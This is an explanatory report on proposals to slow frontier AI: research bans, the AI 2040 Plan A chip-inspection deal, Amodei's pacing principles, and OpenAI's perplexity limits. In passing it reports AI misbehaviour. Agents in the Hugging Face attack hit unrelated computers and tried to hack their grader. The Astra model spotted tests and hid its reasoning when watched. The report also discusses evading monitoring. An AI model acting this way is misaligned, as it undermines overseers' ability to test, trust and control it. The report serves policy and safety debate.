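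The US pause on gain-of-function research shows how hard it is to define which methods a research ban covers. In October 2014 the government stopped funding experiments that might make the influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous. It exempted some projects, and in December 2017 it replaced the pause with case-by-case review. The pause applied only to federal money, so private and foreign laboratories could carry on. Scientists and politicians later argued for years about whether American-funded work on coronaviruses in Wuhan counted as gain-of-function research. A ban on AI research would lead to similar arguments, and researchers would risk prison rather than the loss of a grant.

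Cryptography is more like AI in that businesses wanted it. The United States treated it as a military technology and restricted its spread until 1996. By then companies needed it to trade online, and their demand helped end the restrictions. AI companies already have far more customers and money than the makers of encryption software had, so they could fight a ban harder.

These cases suggest that a research ban lasts longest when it covers a distinct act with little commercial value, or when the dangerous technology also needs a scarce material. Frontier AI currently depends on scarce chips, but each improvement in methods reduces the number required. The research ban and the chip controls therefore depend on each other.

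### Freedom, boundaries and safety work

Scher and colleagues agree that restricting research is usually a bad idea, but argue that the halt would fail without this ban. Critics charge that the ban would help authoritarian governments. Scher and colleagues reply that the present course is worse, because a successful company might leave between one and ten people in control of superintelligence. They note that governments already inspect nuclear plants and restrict nuclear publications, and they suggest narrow legal powers, international oversight and openness as safeguards.

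The reply shows that doing nothing also threatens freedom, but not that governments would use the new powers only against dangerous research. Scher's later paper lists political repression and the suppression of legitimate science among the main risks. It recommends very careful safeguards for the most intrusive methods but does not work them out.

A vague boundary would make abuse easier. Training on human feedback serves both alignment and capabilities research, so officials could classify an experiment in it as either. The draft is also unclear in places. Its list of forbidden work mentions methods for training AI, while its commentary also includes better ways of running a finished model. The drafters propose a research division that can clarify the rules and answer questions. Scher adds that scientists could register their plans in advance to avoid breaking the law by accident, but concedes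 that the later effects of research are hard to predict. Cautious scientists would probably avoid work near the boundary, including some useful research that the treaty allows.

Under the treaty, alignment researchers could still run existing models, train small ones freely, and retrain larger ones within limits. The small-model experiment on emergent misalignment would easily be allowed. But researchers could not study failures that appear only in stronger models, which was Belrose's main concern. They also could not build stronger AI systems to do alignment research. Scher and colleagues reply that the first systems able to do this research might be too weak to solve the problem or might be misaligned themselves, while stronger ones would bring the danger closer. They accept that using AI this way could work but call it an irresponsible gamble.

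Secret research is a harder problem. Scher knows of no reliable way to find every cluster of eight H100s in the world. The drafters expected to detect large projects because these would also need rare experts, and someone might notice them missing from their usual jobs. That safeguard weakens as AI takes over research. In August 2025 the drafters thought it was not obvious that people running existing models could do much to bring superintelligence closer, so the treaty let them continue under light monitoring. METR's findings at Anthropic suggest this no longer holds.

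If a model can do forbidden research, officials have to monitor how people use models as well as how they train them. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but Barnett notes that a cluster of a few chips can then run it. A government also couldn't easily prove to its rivals that it had deleted every copy. A treaty signed today would therefore need more intrusive monitoring than the 2025 draft describes, and that monitoring gets harder with each stronger research model that companies train before the signing.

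## AI 2040: Plan A, a US-China deal to delay superintelligence by ten years

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, published *AI 2040*, a year-by-year scenario in which the United States and China agree to slow AI development so that superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. Development would continue under inspection rather than halt. The group presents the scenario as a recommendation, not a prediction. *AI 2040* assumes that the American government chooses wisely, while other countries follow their own interests and cheat if they would benefit.

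| Date in the scenario | What happens |
|---|---|
| 2029 | The two governments make the deal, and development stops for about six months while inspectors set up monitoring |
| Early 2030s | Development resumes under a ceiling on capability, which both governments raise at the same rate |
| Mid-2030s | A second pause begins when AI matches the best human experts |
| 2040 | Researchers have solved alignment, and AI goes on to superintelligence |

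Companies could still build data centres and sell AI during the second pause. *AI 2040: Plan A* forecasts that the economy will double about once a year, and that only 8% of Americans will have paid work by 2036–37. In *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, Zvi says he thinks these forecasts are too optimistic, but that slower growth would hardly change the recommendations.

AI 2040: Plan A puts the second pause at expert level, arguing that people could control such AI even if it were misaligned. The AI would run in guarded data centres with outside connections so slow that copying a model out would take decades. AI systems from rival companies and countries would monitor its work. Researchers would use it to build more trustworthy AI, then set enormous numbers of copies to work on alignment.

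In 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Daniel Kokotajlo, one of Plan A's six authors, says that human researchers alone would probably need more than a decade. He thinks a billion honest AI researchers, each thinking a hundred times as fast as a person, might need a few years. If they failed, the pause could continue past 2040. Nate Soares expects that people and AI working together would settle on wrong answers, but he thinks the attempt might produce evidence that persuades leaders to shut down AI development.

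The authors put the chance that something like Plan A happens at 5% to 20%. Even if it does, Kokotajlo puts the chance of catastrophe at roughly 15%. Together these figures give a 4% to 17% chance that governments adopt the plan and avoid catastrophe. Kokotajlo still prefers the plan to the alternatives, because he thinks people would more likely than not lose control of AI in a race. According to Lawfare, the authors raised their estimate of the chance that the plan would happen from 15% to 18% after the Hugging Face breach.

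Kokotajlo's team has played about 100 tabletop exercises on the future of AI. About ten began with the US and Chinese governments already interested in such a deal, and those went much better on average. This is weak evidence, because one of the players decides whether the AI is aligned. The exercises are more useful for finding gaps in the plan than for estimating its chances of success.

Both governments would also have to want the deal. Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the scenario's text, argues in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* that China would accept because it is losing the race and would prefer an enforced tie. The United States may be harder to persuade, because in the scenario its share of the world's AI compute falls from 80% to 35% while China's rises from 8% to 20%. One critic Zvi cites instead expects that China would accept equality but never a deal that left America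 ahead.

### Tracing and inspecting chips

Neither government would trust the other, so each would need a way to catch the other cheating. New chips would be easier to monitor because few companies design or make them. Both governments would order these companies to supply only licensed customers, and auditors from both sides would check that they complied.

Most existing chips are in data centres too large to hide. 404 Media's *Researchers are hunting America for hidden datacenters* describes how Epoch AI studied a data centre that Meta is building in Ohio, using land-use maps, gas turbine permits, and satellite and aerial images of cooling equipment. Epoch AI estimated that the site uses 691 megawatts of power and has cost $18 billion so far. Inspectors would trace the remaining chips through the sales records of chipmakers and their customers. *AI 2040: Plan A* estimates that governments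 could account for 98.5% of existing chips in these ways.

Smuggling makes that figure look optimistic. Epoch AI's central estimate is that smuggled chips made up about 3% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Sales records trace these chips only to the front companies that bought them, so inspectors would have to find at least half of the chips by other means.

Owners would then move their chips to licensed data centres, where the other country's auditors could check that the monitoring equipment was working and that nobody had tampered with it. These centres would be of two kinds:

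- **Centres that serve customers** would have connections between chips too slow for efficient training. Customers' conversations would stay private.
- **Research centres** would publish logs of their work as it happened, including how they trained each model. Axios quotes Kokotajlo as saying that companies should disclose "everything but the model weights", the numbers that make up a finished model.

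Slow connections are a weaker safeguard now that developers can train large models with far less data traffic. They also wouldn't stop a company from running AI researchers in a data centre meant for customers. Those researchers would still need somewhere to run large experiments, and inspectors would have the best chance of catching them there.

The monitoring would be cheap. The initial equipment would cost less than $10 billion, and after that monitoring would add perhaps 0.1% to 1% to the cost of each new data centre, or $18 million to $180 million for one as expensive as Meta's.

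Time is a bigger problem. Alexander reports that the tools would take one to two years to prepare, but the first pause lasts only six months, so engineers would have to start well before the deal. Friedman points out in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that, by the project's own assessment, core work on physical inspection and large-scale monitoring has not started or is behind schedule. Kokotajlo's median estimate is that AI will have fully automated AI research by the end of 2028, before the scenario's deal begins.

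He now wishes the scenario had shown the United States regulating its own companies first. This would protect against a breakthrough during the negotiations, and he thinks China would take an American offer more seriously if American companies already carried some of the burden.

### What the hidden chips could do

If China hid 1.5% of its chips, the earlier estimates of its compute imply that the hidden chips would equal 42,000 to 69,000 of Nvidia's H100s, enough for 50 to 80 training runs of 10²⁵ FLOP a year. A covert project of that size could train powerful models, but AI 2040: Plan A argues that such a project's research would be too slow to overtake the open projects. For a case in which China builds a secret data centre under a hydroelectric power station, the paper estimates that the hidden chips would need more than a decade to produce an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly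 improves itself.

Kokotajlo guesses that ten times as much compute makes AI research about three times as fast. Tom Davidson, a researcher at the think tank Forethought, uses a figure of five times, taken from the project's own work. If ten times as much compute makes research *k* times as fast, a project with 1/*r* of a company's compute takes roughly *k*^(log₁₀ *r*) times as long to do the same research.

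The table assumes that the leading company has a fifth of the world's AI chips and that, without restrictions, it would need a year to get from automated AI research to superintelligence. It uses the scenario's shares of compute before the deal, 80% for the United States and 8% for China.

| Country that hides 1.5% of its chips | Hidden chips as a share of the leading company's | Time needed if *k* = 3 | Time needed if *k* = 5 |
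|---|---|---|---|
| China | 1/167 | 11 years | 36 years |
| United States | 1/17 | 4 years | 7 years |

The result for China agrees with the estimate in *AI 2040*, but a covert American project could finish well before 2040. With *k* = 3, inspectors would have to trace about 99.8% of American chips to make such a project take ten years. China would therefore have good reason to demand that inspectors trace more than 98.5% of them. If the leading company needed only six months, all the times in the table would halve.

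Other factors would slow a covert project further. In the scenario, the world's AI compute grows about fivefold a year from 2030 to 2033, so a covert project's share of the total would shrink more than a hundredfold if it could get no new chips. A reader commenting on the plan added that most AI chips wear out after about five years. The open projects could also speed up if their governments suspected a covert project was catching up.

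But a covert project could copy every method the open projects published, so it would need to do only the research the deal forbids. Because the open projects would be deliberately holding back, the covert project could overtake them while working much more slowly than an unrestricted company.

Kokotajlo replies that anyone who thinks a small covert project could reach superintelligence in two years should expect today's companies to reach it in a few months. That is a good argument against continuing the race, but it doesn't make the deal less vulnerable to cheating.

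### Why the deal is temporary

Alexander gives several reasons to finish within a decade or two. Arms control agreements tend to break down. The START treaties between the United States and Russia lasted a few decades before the final one expired in 2026, and the nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years. Covert projects also get closer to success every year. Better chips and methods may eventually let people train dangerous AI on university computers, and inspectors could not find them all. Meanwhile, the world remains exposed to nuclear war and engineered pandemics, which safe superintelligence might prevent.

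For the same reasons, the authors prefer Plan A to a complete shutdown, which they call Plan S. Kokotajlo says he might switch to Plan S if he became convinced that governments could keep such a deal for decades.

One reader of the AI Futures Project's announcement suggested destroying chip factories and their equipment, to reduce the danger if the deal broke down. Countries that wanted to race again would then need 10 to 20 years to rebuild. One author replied that this might be as good as Plan A or better, but that a covert project would gain more from its hidden chips if everyone else had stopped. The reader thought spies would probably find such a project, and that countries willing to destroy their own factories would not hesitate to bomb it.

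### What happens if the deal collapses

Plan A restricts new methods more than new chips, so it creates a very large overhang. In Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*, Davidson compares the new data centres to dry wood in the path of a fire. Under the plan, the world's AI compute grows about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. If the deal then fails, companies can use all of it to race. The table shows how long an intelligence explosion would last in that case, assuming it would have taken a year without the deal.

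| Effect of ten times as much compute | If the deal collapses in 2033 | If it collapses in 2040 |
|---|---|---|
| Research goes three times as fast | 6 weeks | 4 to 5 days |
| Research goes five times as fast | 2 weeks | 14 hours |

In a comment on *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*, a reader objected that some experiments take a week however many chips a company has. The shortest times are therefore implausible, but even six weeks would leave governments little time to react. The two tables also show that if research depends heavily on compute, a covert project is slow but a collapse is very dangerous. Less dependence on compute reduces that danger but gives a covert project a better chance.

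"AI 2040: Plan A" proposes a safeguard called "mutually assured compute destruction". Each country's new chips would stop working unless they regularly received a code from the other country. As a cruder backup, the United States would build its new data centres in Mongolia and China would build its own in Canada, so that each country could seize or destroy the other's data centres without attacking the other's home territory. If the deal broke down, both countries would lose the chips they had added since it began.

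Davidson doubts that threatening to destroy a cheater's chips would work. A government would have to detect the cheating and destroy the chips within days, and the cheater could copy its models elsewhere first. Fear of losing its own data centres might also deter China from attacking those of a cheating America. Both countries would keep chips equal to their compute before the deal in protected storage, so mutual destruction in 2040 would reduce China's compute from more than half of America's to a tenth. To stop America from rebuilding, China would also have to destroy America's chip factories and robots, and would lose its own in return. By then these would make up most of both economies.

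Kokotajlo wants destroying data centres to require a large sacrifice, so that nobody does it over a tariff. He thinks a government would accept that sacrifice if it expected a rival's superintelligence to conquer or kill its people. If other countries were less frightened, they might let the United States go ahead with superintelligence and hope for the best. He thinks even that would be safer than today's race, because researchers would have had several more years to prepare. The plan relies on governments judging the danger correctly. Kokotajlo says the most likely way for Plan A to fail is for regulators to approve a dangerous AI by mistake.

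Davidson would start the other way round, by banning new data centres and chip factories and letting methods improve slowly. If the deal then failed, companies would need years to build more chips. Governments could also switch to Plan A later, but would find it very hard to give up existing data centres. He concedes that new methods are more likely than extra chips to make AI reasoning unreadable, and that they leak more easily to covert projects.

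Kokotajlo calls this a reasonable alternative. He prefers to add chips because people can destroy a data centre but can't uninvent a method, and because the techniques that keep existing AI under control may fail on new kinds of AI. Spare compute would also help developers use safer designs that need more of it. If an AI that reasons in readable text needs ten times as much compute as one that doesn't, a company whose compute is growing quickly can make up the difference within a year or two.

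*AI 2040: Plan A* also describes a fallback, Plan B, in case the United States and China never reach a deal. Under Plan B, the United States slows down somewhat and tries to hold China back, through sabotage if necessary. This resembles the "mutual assured AI malfunction" that Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang described in their 2025 paper *Superintelligence Strategy*, where the threat of sabotage deters any state from trying to dominate the others through AI. *AI 2040: Plan A* favors a negotiated deal because sabotage could lead to war.

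### Cheaper methods

Inspecting large data centres would not stop a small group that discovered a much cheaper way to build powerful AI. One reader thought such a discovery was likely and wanted governments to ban researchers from sharing advances, much as they restrict nuclear secrets. Plan A would instead require companies to publish new methods, and regulators would decide which ones the companies could use.

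"AI 2040: Plan A" suggests that compulsory publication might itself slow research, because a company gains less from a discovery that its rivals can copy. One reader replied that the first company to use a method would still have an advantage. Another cited a podcast host's argument that the chance to publish would attract researchers. Romeo Dean, who co-wrote the plan, found this argument compelling and conceded that most of the slowdown would have to come from regulation.

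The reader who wanted to destroy chip factories doubted that regulators could manage it. They imagined an Indian company publishing a vague paper about making its AI more pleasant to use, while academics notice that the AI also seems smarter. In this scenario, America's regulator has only 200 staff and is busy with complaints about bias and data centres at sea. By the time it contacts its Indian counterpart, European and American companies have copied the method. The reader thought such a system might at best halve the pace of progress.

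Secrecy also has a serious drawback. Another participant asked what would happen if officials in Washington and Beijing learned of an extremely efficient method and kept it from everyone else. Each government could then run a superintelligence without the other knowing. Secrecy would keep the method from small groups, but the two governments that had it would be the organisations best able to hide a project.

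### Whether restraint concentrates power

Carlsmith's March 2026 essay on restraint includes the objection that slowing AI may concentrate power. Somebody has to decide who may own chips and what they may do with them, and officials who can stop everyone else's projects may exempt their own. The futurist Ramez Naam raises a similar objection to Plan A. According to Zvi, Naam accepts that Plan A is meant to prevent tyranny but calls its proposals "profoundly authoritarian" and thinks they violate at least the spirit of the US Constitution's protections for speech and privacy.

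Kokotajlo thinks the plan would make power less concentrated. In a race, a company that is six months ahead when AI begins to improve itself could end up far more powerful than everyone else. A slowdown would keep that lead small, and published research would let companies in other countries catch up. Each country would supervise its own companies and argue with other countries about theirs, so there would be no global regulator.

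Openness would also make some abuses easier to detect. Outsiders who could read the training logs would be more likely to notice if a company trained a popular chatbot to favour its preferred candidate, or if a president sought an AI with a secret loyalty to him. They could also see whether a regulator was punishing one company for something it allowed another to do.

Plan A responds well to the fear that one developer will gain too much power, but less well to the fear that governments will. Anyone could read how to build a leading AI, but building one would require licensed chips. Officials would control the licences, and countries other than the United States and China would have little say. The logs would record how developers trained an AI, but a government could still use that AI in private to watch or manipulate its citizens.

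Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, notes that the off switches would also let two to five governments shut down much of the world's AI compute. He still considers this better than a system that let governments cut off people they disliked and exempt themselves, because a government that used the switch would shut down its own chips too.

Davidson worries that if the deal failed after China had gained more chips and seen all of America's methods, China might win the race that followed. He thinks its victory would probably produce a single global dictator. He still expects Plan A to reduce the risk of an AI takeover by more than it increases this one. In one of the Plan A exercises, the AI was aligned, but the American president became a dictator and divided the world with Xi Jinping.

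Much therefore depends on the openness rules, which Kokotajlo thinks are probably the least likely part of the plan to happen. Some of his co-authors thought ordinary audits would be enough. In *Total research transparency would be nice*, a METR employee points out that full openness would make companies lose their most valuable secrets and the United States lose much of its lead, and expects a more limited system based on outside auditors. Auditors could check whether a company was staying under the capability ceiling, but if they reported only to governments, the public would have no independent way to find out whether officials themselves were breaking the rules.

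## The leading developers' 2026 proposals to slow down together

Plan A depends on a deal between two governments in 2029. From September to December 2026, frontier developers made proposals they could act on sooner. Anthropic's Dario Amodei asked for laws that would slow all the leading American companies at once. OpenAI's leaders asked developers to agree on limits on how capable their models could become. Both companies also paused some of their own work, but only for weeks.

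### What changed over the summer

The calls came after the July petition and within days of Jacob Coxon's resignation. On 6 September OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the essay *An Alien Mind* (2026). In it he recalls a night in 2023 when early results convinced him that he would live to see machines "meaningfully smarter than ourselves". Six days later Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), which gives two reasons why he now wants a slowdown.

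The first is speed. Amodei writes that AI has advanced drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI now helps to build the next generation. According to Anthropic's own figures, reported in Infobae's *Anthropic plantea tres mediciones para saber qué tan rápido avanza la IA* (2026), Claude has led 26% of the company's AI research and development since August and taken some part in more than 90% of it.

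METR's November estimate of a 1.9-fold speed-up at Anthropic supports him. METR's staff had access to internal data from 12 August to 29 October, including measurements of training runs and test results for unreleased models. *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, uncutnews.ch's German reprint of their report, warns that much of the evidence Anthropic redacted could plausibly be read in several ways, so the public has to rely on METR's judgment more than is ideal.

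Amodei's second reason is the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI's agents attacked computers unrelated to their task, sacrificed themselves to help the group, and tried to hack the program that graded them. The damage was small, but Amodei fears that within 6 to 12 months an equally misaligned but more capable swarm could take over much of the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He gives no calculation to support this. He also points out that milder incidents had happened at other companies, including Anthropic.

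### Amodei's three steps

By "pacing", Amodei means that companies take enough time to align and safeguard each model, and that outside evaluators confirm it. Training and technical progress would continue. He proposes three steps, which need not happen strictly in order:

1. **Embedded evaluators.** Each frontier company gives outside evaluators, such as METR, lasting access like that of an employee. They check whether the company keeps its safety promises, report incidents, and examine how it trains models as well as the finished models.
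2. **Coordination among democracies.** Frontier companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Amodei notes that some of this would be legally difficult without government support.
3. **Global coordination.** Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones, chiefly China, as far as they can verify compliance.

The first step supports the other two, because a company that slows down needs to know that its rivals have too. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, Amodei wants companies to start setting voluntary standards while legislators work on laws, since legislation may take too long.

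Amodei describes four levels of agreement with China, each more demanding than the last. The lowest is a ban on AI-assisted biological weapons and the highest is a full pause, according to The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI’s speed?* The third is a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, modelled on the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT), in which the United States and the Soviet Union capped their missiles. In *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China*, Shultz (2026) reports that Amodei told CBS News the United States and China could probably agree on the weapons ban.

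In the New Indian Express article, Aditya Sinha doubts the comparison with SALT. Satellites could count missiles, but a data centre training its own successor looks the same from outside as one answering users' questions. In 1963 the nuclear powers banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but not underground, because they could not detect underground tests from a distance. By that standard, a speed limit on AI would have to wait until each side could inspect the other's data centres, and Plan A tries to arrange such inspections.

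Until such an agreement exists, Amodei thinks American companies should slow down by no more than their lead over China. He argues that if they slowed more, projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party would pull ahead, run the same alignment risks and, if they survived those risks, be able to dominate democracies militarily. He therefore wants tighter controls on chips and chipmaking equipment, action against unauthorised distillation, and better protection against model theft.

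### Whether one or two years would be enough

Amodei thought calls for a pause made little sense in 2023. The models of that time could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to a significant degree, so studying their alignment was like trying to learn human psychology from bacteria. Current models can do both, which makes them "an almost endless gold mine" for researchers. He believes that if companies spent an extra year or two on alignment before models reach critical capabilities, they could greatly reduce the chance that something goes seriously wrong. The time would also go to interpretability, testing, more careful operations and public debate.

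This is the argument for saving a slowdown until crunch time, and the research on recent incidents gives it some support. But it is hard to reconcile with Amodei's limit on how far America may slow. He says the American lead over Chinese models is rarely more than 6 to 12 months, so an American slowdown that used up the whole lead would gain a year at best, the bottom of the range he hopes for, and perhaps only six months. Two years would require a much larger lead or Chinese cooperation. Chinese developers might also slow down if they had fewer new American models to copy, but Amodei's limit leaves no margin if they don't.

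How companies use a delay matters as much as how long it lasts. According to figures Infobae reports, Anthropic spent 6% of its research and development compute on safety in one week of July. At that share, a year's delay would give safety researchers as much additional compute as doubling the share to 12% would give them in a year without a delay. More compute doesn't replace time to think, but a company could double the share on its own, without China's consent.

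Amodei also assumes that careful work can make the danger very small. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger thezvi objects that Amodei asserts this without arguing for it, and complains that he has never said whether he would want an indefinite pause if every country took part. If alignment is much harder than Amodei thinks, an extra year might leave companies better organised but no closer to solving it.

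### Five principles for a law

On 30 November Amodei published a sequel, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He still considers stopping AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", because he thinks that authoritarian states must not develop advanced AI first and that people can build it safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. The sequel outlines a law for frontier companies that would exempt smaller ones. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* summarises the proposal.

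| Principle | What the law would require |
|---|---|
| Risk assessment | Companies assess alignment, monitoring and security when they start to train a frontier model or use it internally, as well as before release, and report serious incidents |
| Testing and audits | Government agencies or licensed testers examine models for dangers such as loss of control, and regulators can block training, internal use or release |
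| Embedded evaluators | Every frontier company admits them |
| A speed limit on self-improvement | A much more capable model has to wait 60 to 90 days before it may help build the next one |
| Pacing | Regulators block models above set capability thresholds unless safety has improved to match |

Amodei distinguishes between using AI to assist researchers, which Anthropic already does, and full recursive self-improvement, in which a model builds its successor with no human involvement. He thinks today's AI can't do this but may soon be able to, and he calls it "dangerous and ill-advised" for any company. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that he compares the waiting period to a control rod in a nuclear reactor, which keeps a chain reaction under control. During the waiting period, people could study the new model, and the model could do safety work. A qualified agency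 could extend the period.

To see what the wait would do, suppose a new model needs 120 days to build its successor, and each later model needs half as long as the one before.

| Wait before each model may start | First successor | Fourth successor |
|---|---|---|
| None | Day 120 | Day 225 |
| 14 days | Day 134 | Day 281 |
| 60 days | Day 180 | Day 465 |
| 90 days | Day 210 | Day 585 |

Without a wait, the fifth successor and all later ones would arrive before day 240. A fixed wait makes every generation take at least 60 or 90 days, however fast the research becomes. It therefore slows a runaway loop far more than it slows ordinary progress, which is an advantage over a cap that officials would have to keep adjusting.

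The rule has gaps. Older models and human researchers could keep developing the next model during the wait. Because the rule applies only to a "much more capable" model, a company might also advance in many small steps without triggering it. Regulators would need a definition that counts the combined gain from those steps.

The fifth principle has a similar problem. Amodei prefers capability thresholds to caps on compute, but he leaves an agency to set the thresholds and suggests no values. He also says federal law should be a floor that states may exceed, and that complying with it should not protect a company from lawsuits over harm it causes.

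thezvi supports the principles but doubts that they would bind a company that wanted to evade them. For example, Anthropic wrote one safety framework to comply with a California law and kept a separate one that it actually follows, so another company could also satisfy the law on paper. In October someone leaked a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. According to thezvi, in *AI #191*, it resembled another proposal, the FRONTIER Act, but was weaker. That makes it harder to know how strict a law the company would actually accept.

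### OpenAI's limits on superintelligence

A few hours after Amodei's sequel appeared, Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published *People must remain in control of the future*. They propose that developers limit how much more intelligent than people a superintelligence may be. The limit would rise as safety methods improve and human abilities grow. A developer would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each of a series of capability thresholds.

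Their reason differs from Amodei's. They argue that humans might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned AI if it were vastly beyond their understanding. If so, solving alignment would not be enough to lift the limit. They write that they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender humanity's control over its future, and they think society should decide how far AI may exceed human intelligence. Altman wrote on X that monitoring and alignment will be what holds progress back in the near term, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), and he conceded that the details will matter a great deal.

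Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* notes that OpenAI has not said where the first limit should be, who would check that developers respect it, or what would happen to those that don't. OpenAI would rely on an agreement among developers, whereas Amodei would rely on the law. OpenAI has been more specific about how to measure capability.

### Perplexity as a yardstick

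Pachocki had proposed the measure on 22 November in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*. In pretraining, a model learns to predict text, and developers then use other methods to draw out its abilities. Perplexity measures how well the model predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) in text it has not seen.

Suppose a model reads four tokens, and just before each one it had given the right answer a probability of 50%, 25%, 50% and 25%. The calculation has three steps:

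- Take the natural logarithm of each probability and drop the minus sign. This gives 0.69, 1.39, 0.69 and 1.39.
- Average the results. The average, 1.04, is the log-perplexity, which researchers also call the loss.
- Raise *e* (about 2.718) to that power. The result, 2.83, is the perplexity.

On average, the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 2.83 equally likely tokens. Lower perplexity is better. A model that gave the right token a 50% chance every time would have a log-perplexity of 0.69 and a perplexity of 2.

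Pachocki published figures for OpenAI's models, measured on the company's own code. The perplexities in the table follow from those figures if he used natural logarithms, as is usual.

| Log-perplexity | Perplexity | What Pachocki associates with it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 (GPT-3.5) | 2.69 | Fluent conversation |
| 0.91 (GPT-4) | 2.48 | Useful step-by-step reasoning |
| 0.76 | 2.14 | Groundbreaking results in mathematics |
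| 0.68 to 0.70 | 1.97 to 2.01 | Further transformative capabilities, which he cannot predict |

He expects the next surprises in the range shown in the last row. He thinks AI could produce a rush of discoveries about pretraining as soon as 2027, as it recently did in mathematics, and that alignment and monitoring would probably not keep up. He wants developers to agree on a limit, based on perplexity and other measurements, and to stay below it until they reach a definite milestone in monitoring, such as a successor to today's method of reading a model's written reasoning.

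If developers agreed to stop at a score of 0.71, a company could test its model on the shared text at intervals during pretraining and halt the run when the score fell that low, before anyone knew what a stronger model could do. Ordinary capability tests can't give that warning, since people have to think of a dangerous ability before they can test for it. Better training methods also lower perplexity, so a perplexity limit would stay effective as methods improved, while a compute limit would not. A METR employee who posts as Tenobrus made this point in comments quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, though he was unsure that perplexity was exactly the right measure.

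Pachocki names four weaknesses himself. Developers train on different data and test on different text, which makes their perplexity scores hard to compare. Perplexity doesn't correspond to any task people care about. It also leaves out improvements made after pretraining, such as step-by-step reasoning. And nobody knows the lowest possible score, because some text is unpredictable even in principle.

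Differences in how models divide text into tokens show how serious the first problem is. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, each with a total log-loss of 80. If one model divides the passage into 100 tokens and the other into 80, their log-perplexities are 0.8 and 1.0. Only the first would be close to a limit of 0.71. Dividing by the number of characters would remove that difference, but a company that had trained on similar text would still score better. thezvi notes that OpenAI changed the way it divides text between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which may distort its graph.

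How much a small improvement matters depends on the lowest possible log-perplexity, which is unknown. An improvement from 0.76 to 0.68 removes half of the avoidable error if the minimum is 0.60, but only a sixth if it is 0.30. Limits set at equal intervals of log-perplexity could therefore allow much larger jumps in capability as models approach the minimum.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December by publishing Claude's pretraining scores. He welcomed OpenAI's openness but argued that perplexity alone could not be used to restrain frontier AI, because reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results, can greatly improve the model without changing its perplexity. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* gives his comparison of OpenAI's models on Anthropic's version of an index that combines many capability tests.

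| Model | Log-perplexity | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, a considerably more capable model. Similarly, three successive versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet had almost the same log-perplexity but scored 130, 133 and 140 on the index.

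Kaplan also expects companies to game the measure once it determines what they may build. A limit on pretraining alone would push them towards more reinforcement learning, and badly designed rewards can teach a model to pursue a high score for its own sake. That risk is a concern because the agents in the Hugging Face attack tried to hack their grader.

These objections are strong against a limit on perplexity alone, but Pachocki proposed combining it with other measurements. A limit of either 0.89 on perplexity or 145 on the index would have stopped both GPT-4.5 and o3. However, a company can measure the index properly only after building the model. Nathan Lambert, who writes about AI models, argued more broadly in ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk* that nobody can measure the frontier, though he still preferred pacing to a pause.

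Kaplan's alternatives include tests of finished models, direct tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, measurements of how much AI speeds up research, resident auditors, and a delay before a new model helps build the next. He also disclosed that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, so a law capping training runs at that level would not have affected them. This strengthens the case for measuring something other than compute.

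### What the companies have done so far

OpenAI says that in September it paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models to work on safety and security. Rodriguez writes in *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* that the pause stopped OpenAI's largest training run for a few weeks, after the company found that its new model, Astra, was extremely good at hacking. Safety testers then found that Astra could tell about half the time that it was in a test, and that it wrote down much less of its reasoning when told someone was reading it. The testers told OpenAI they couldn't determine whether Astra was safe, but OpenAI released it.

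The pause gave testers time to look for problems, but OpenAI went ahead before they had an answer. It had previously withheld one version, however, GPT-6.1 Astra, because of alignment failures, according to thezvi in *AI #188*.

Anthropic postponed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve the model's alignment and protect it against theft. Amodei says that no incident prompted the delay and that he will extend it if progress is too slow. The company is also holding back the general release of new frontier models until it gets better at detecting misuse. It now waits 14 days before using a newly trained model that advances the frontier to work on the model's successors, except for safety research. Diario TI adds that Anthropic moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work, with more than 100 to follow, and fixed over 18,000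 internal security problems. It describes these measures as experiments, not permanent commitments.

| Action | Cost to the company | What outsiders can check |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's September pause | A few weeks of its largest training run | Very little without access to its training records |
| Anthropic's delayed pretraining | At least six weeks | Very little without such access |
| Anthropic's 14-day wait | Two weeks of a new model's help with research | Very little without such access |
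| Evaluator access | Staff time and some risk to trade secrets | Whatever the evaluators may publish |

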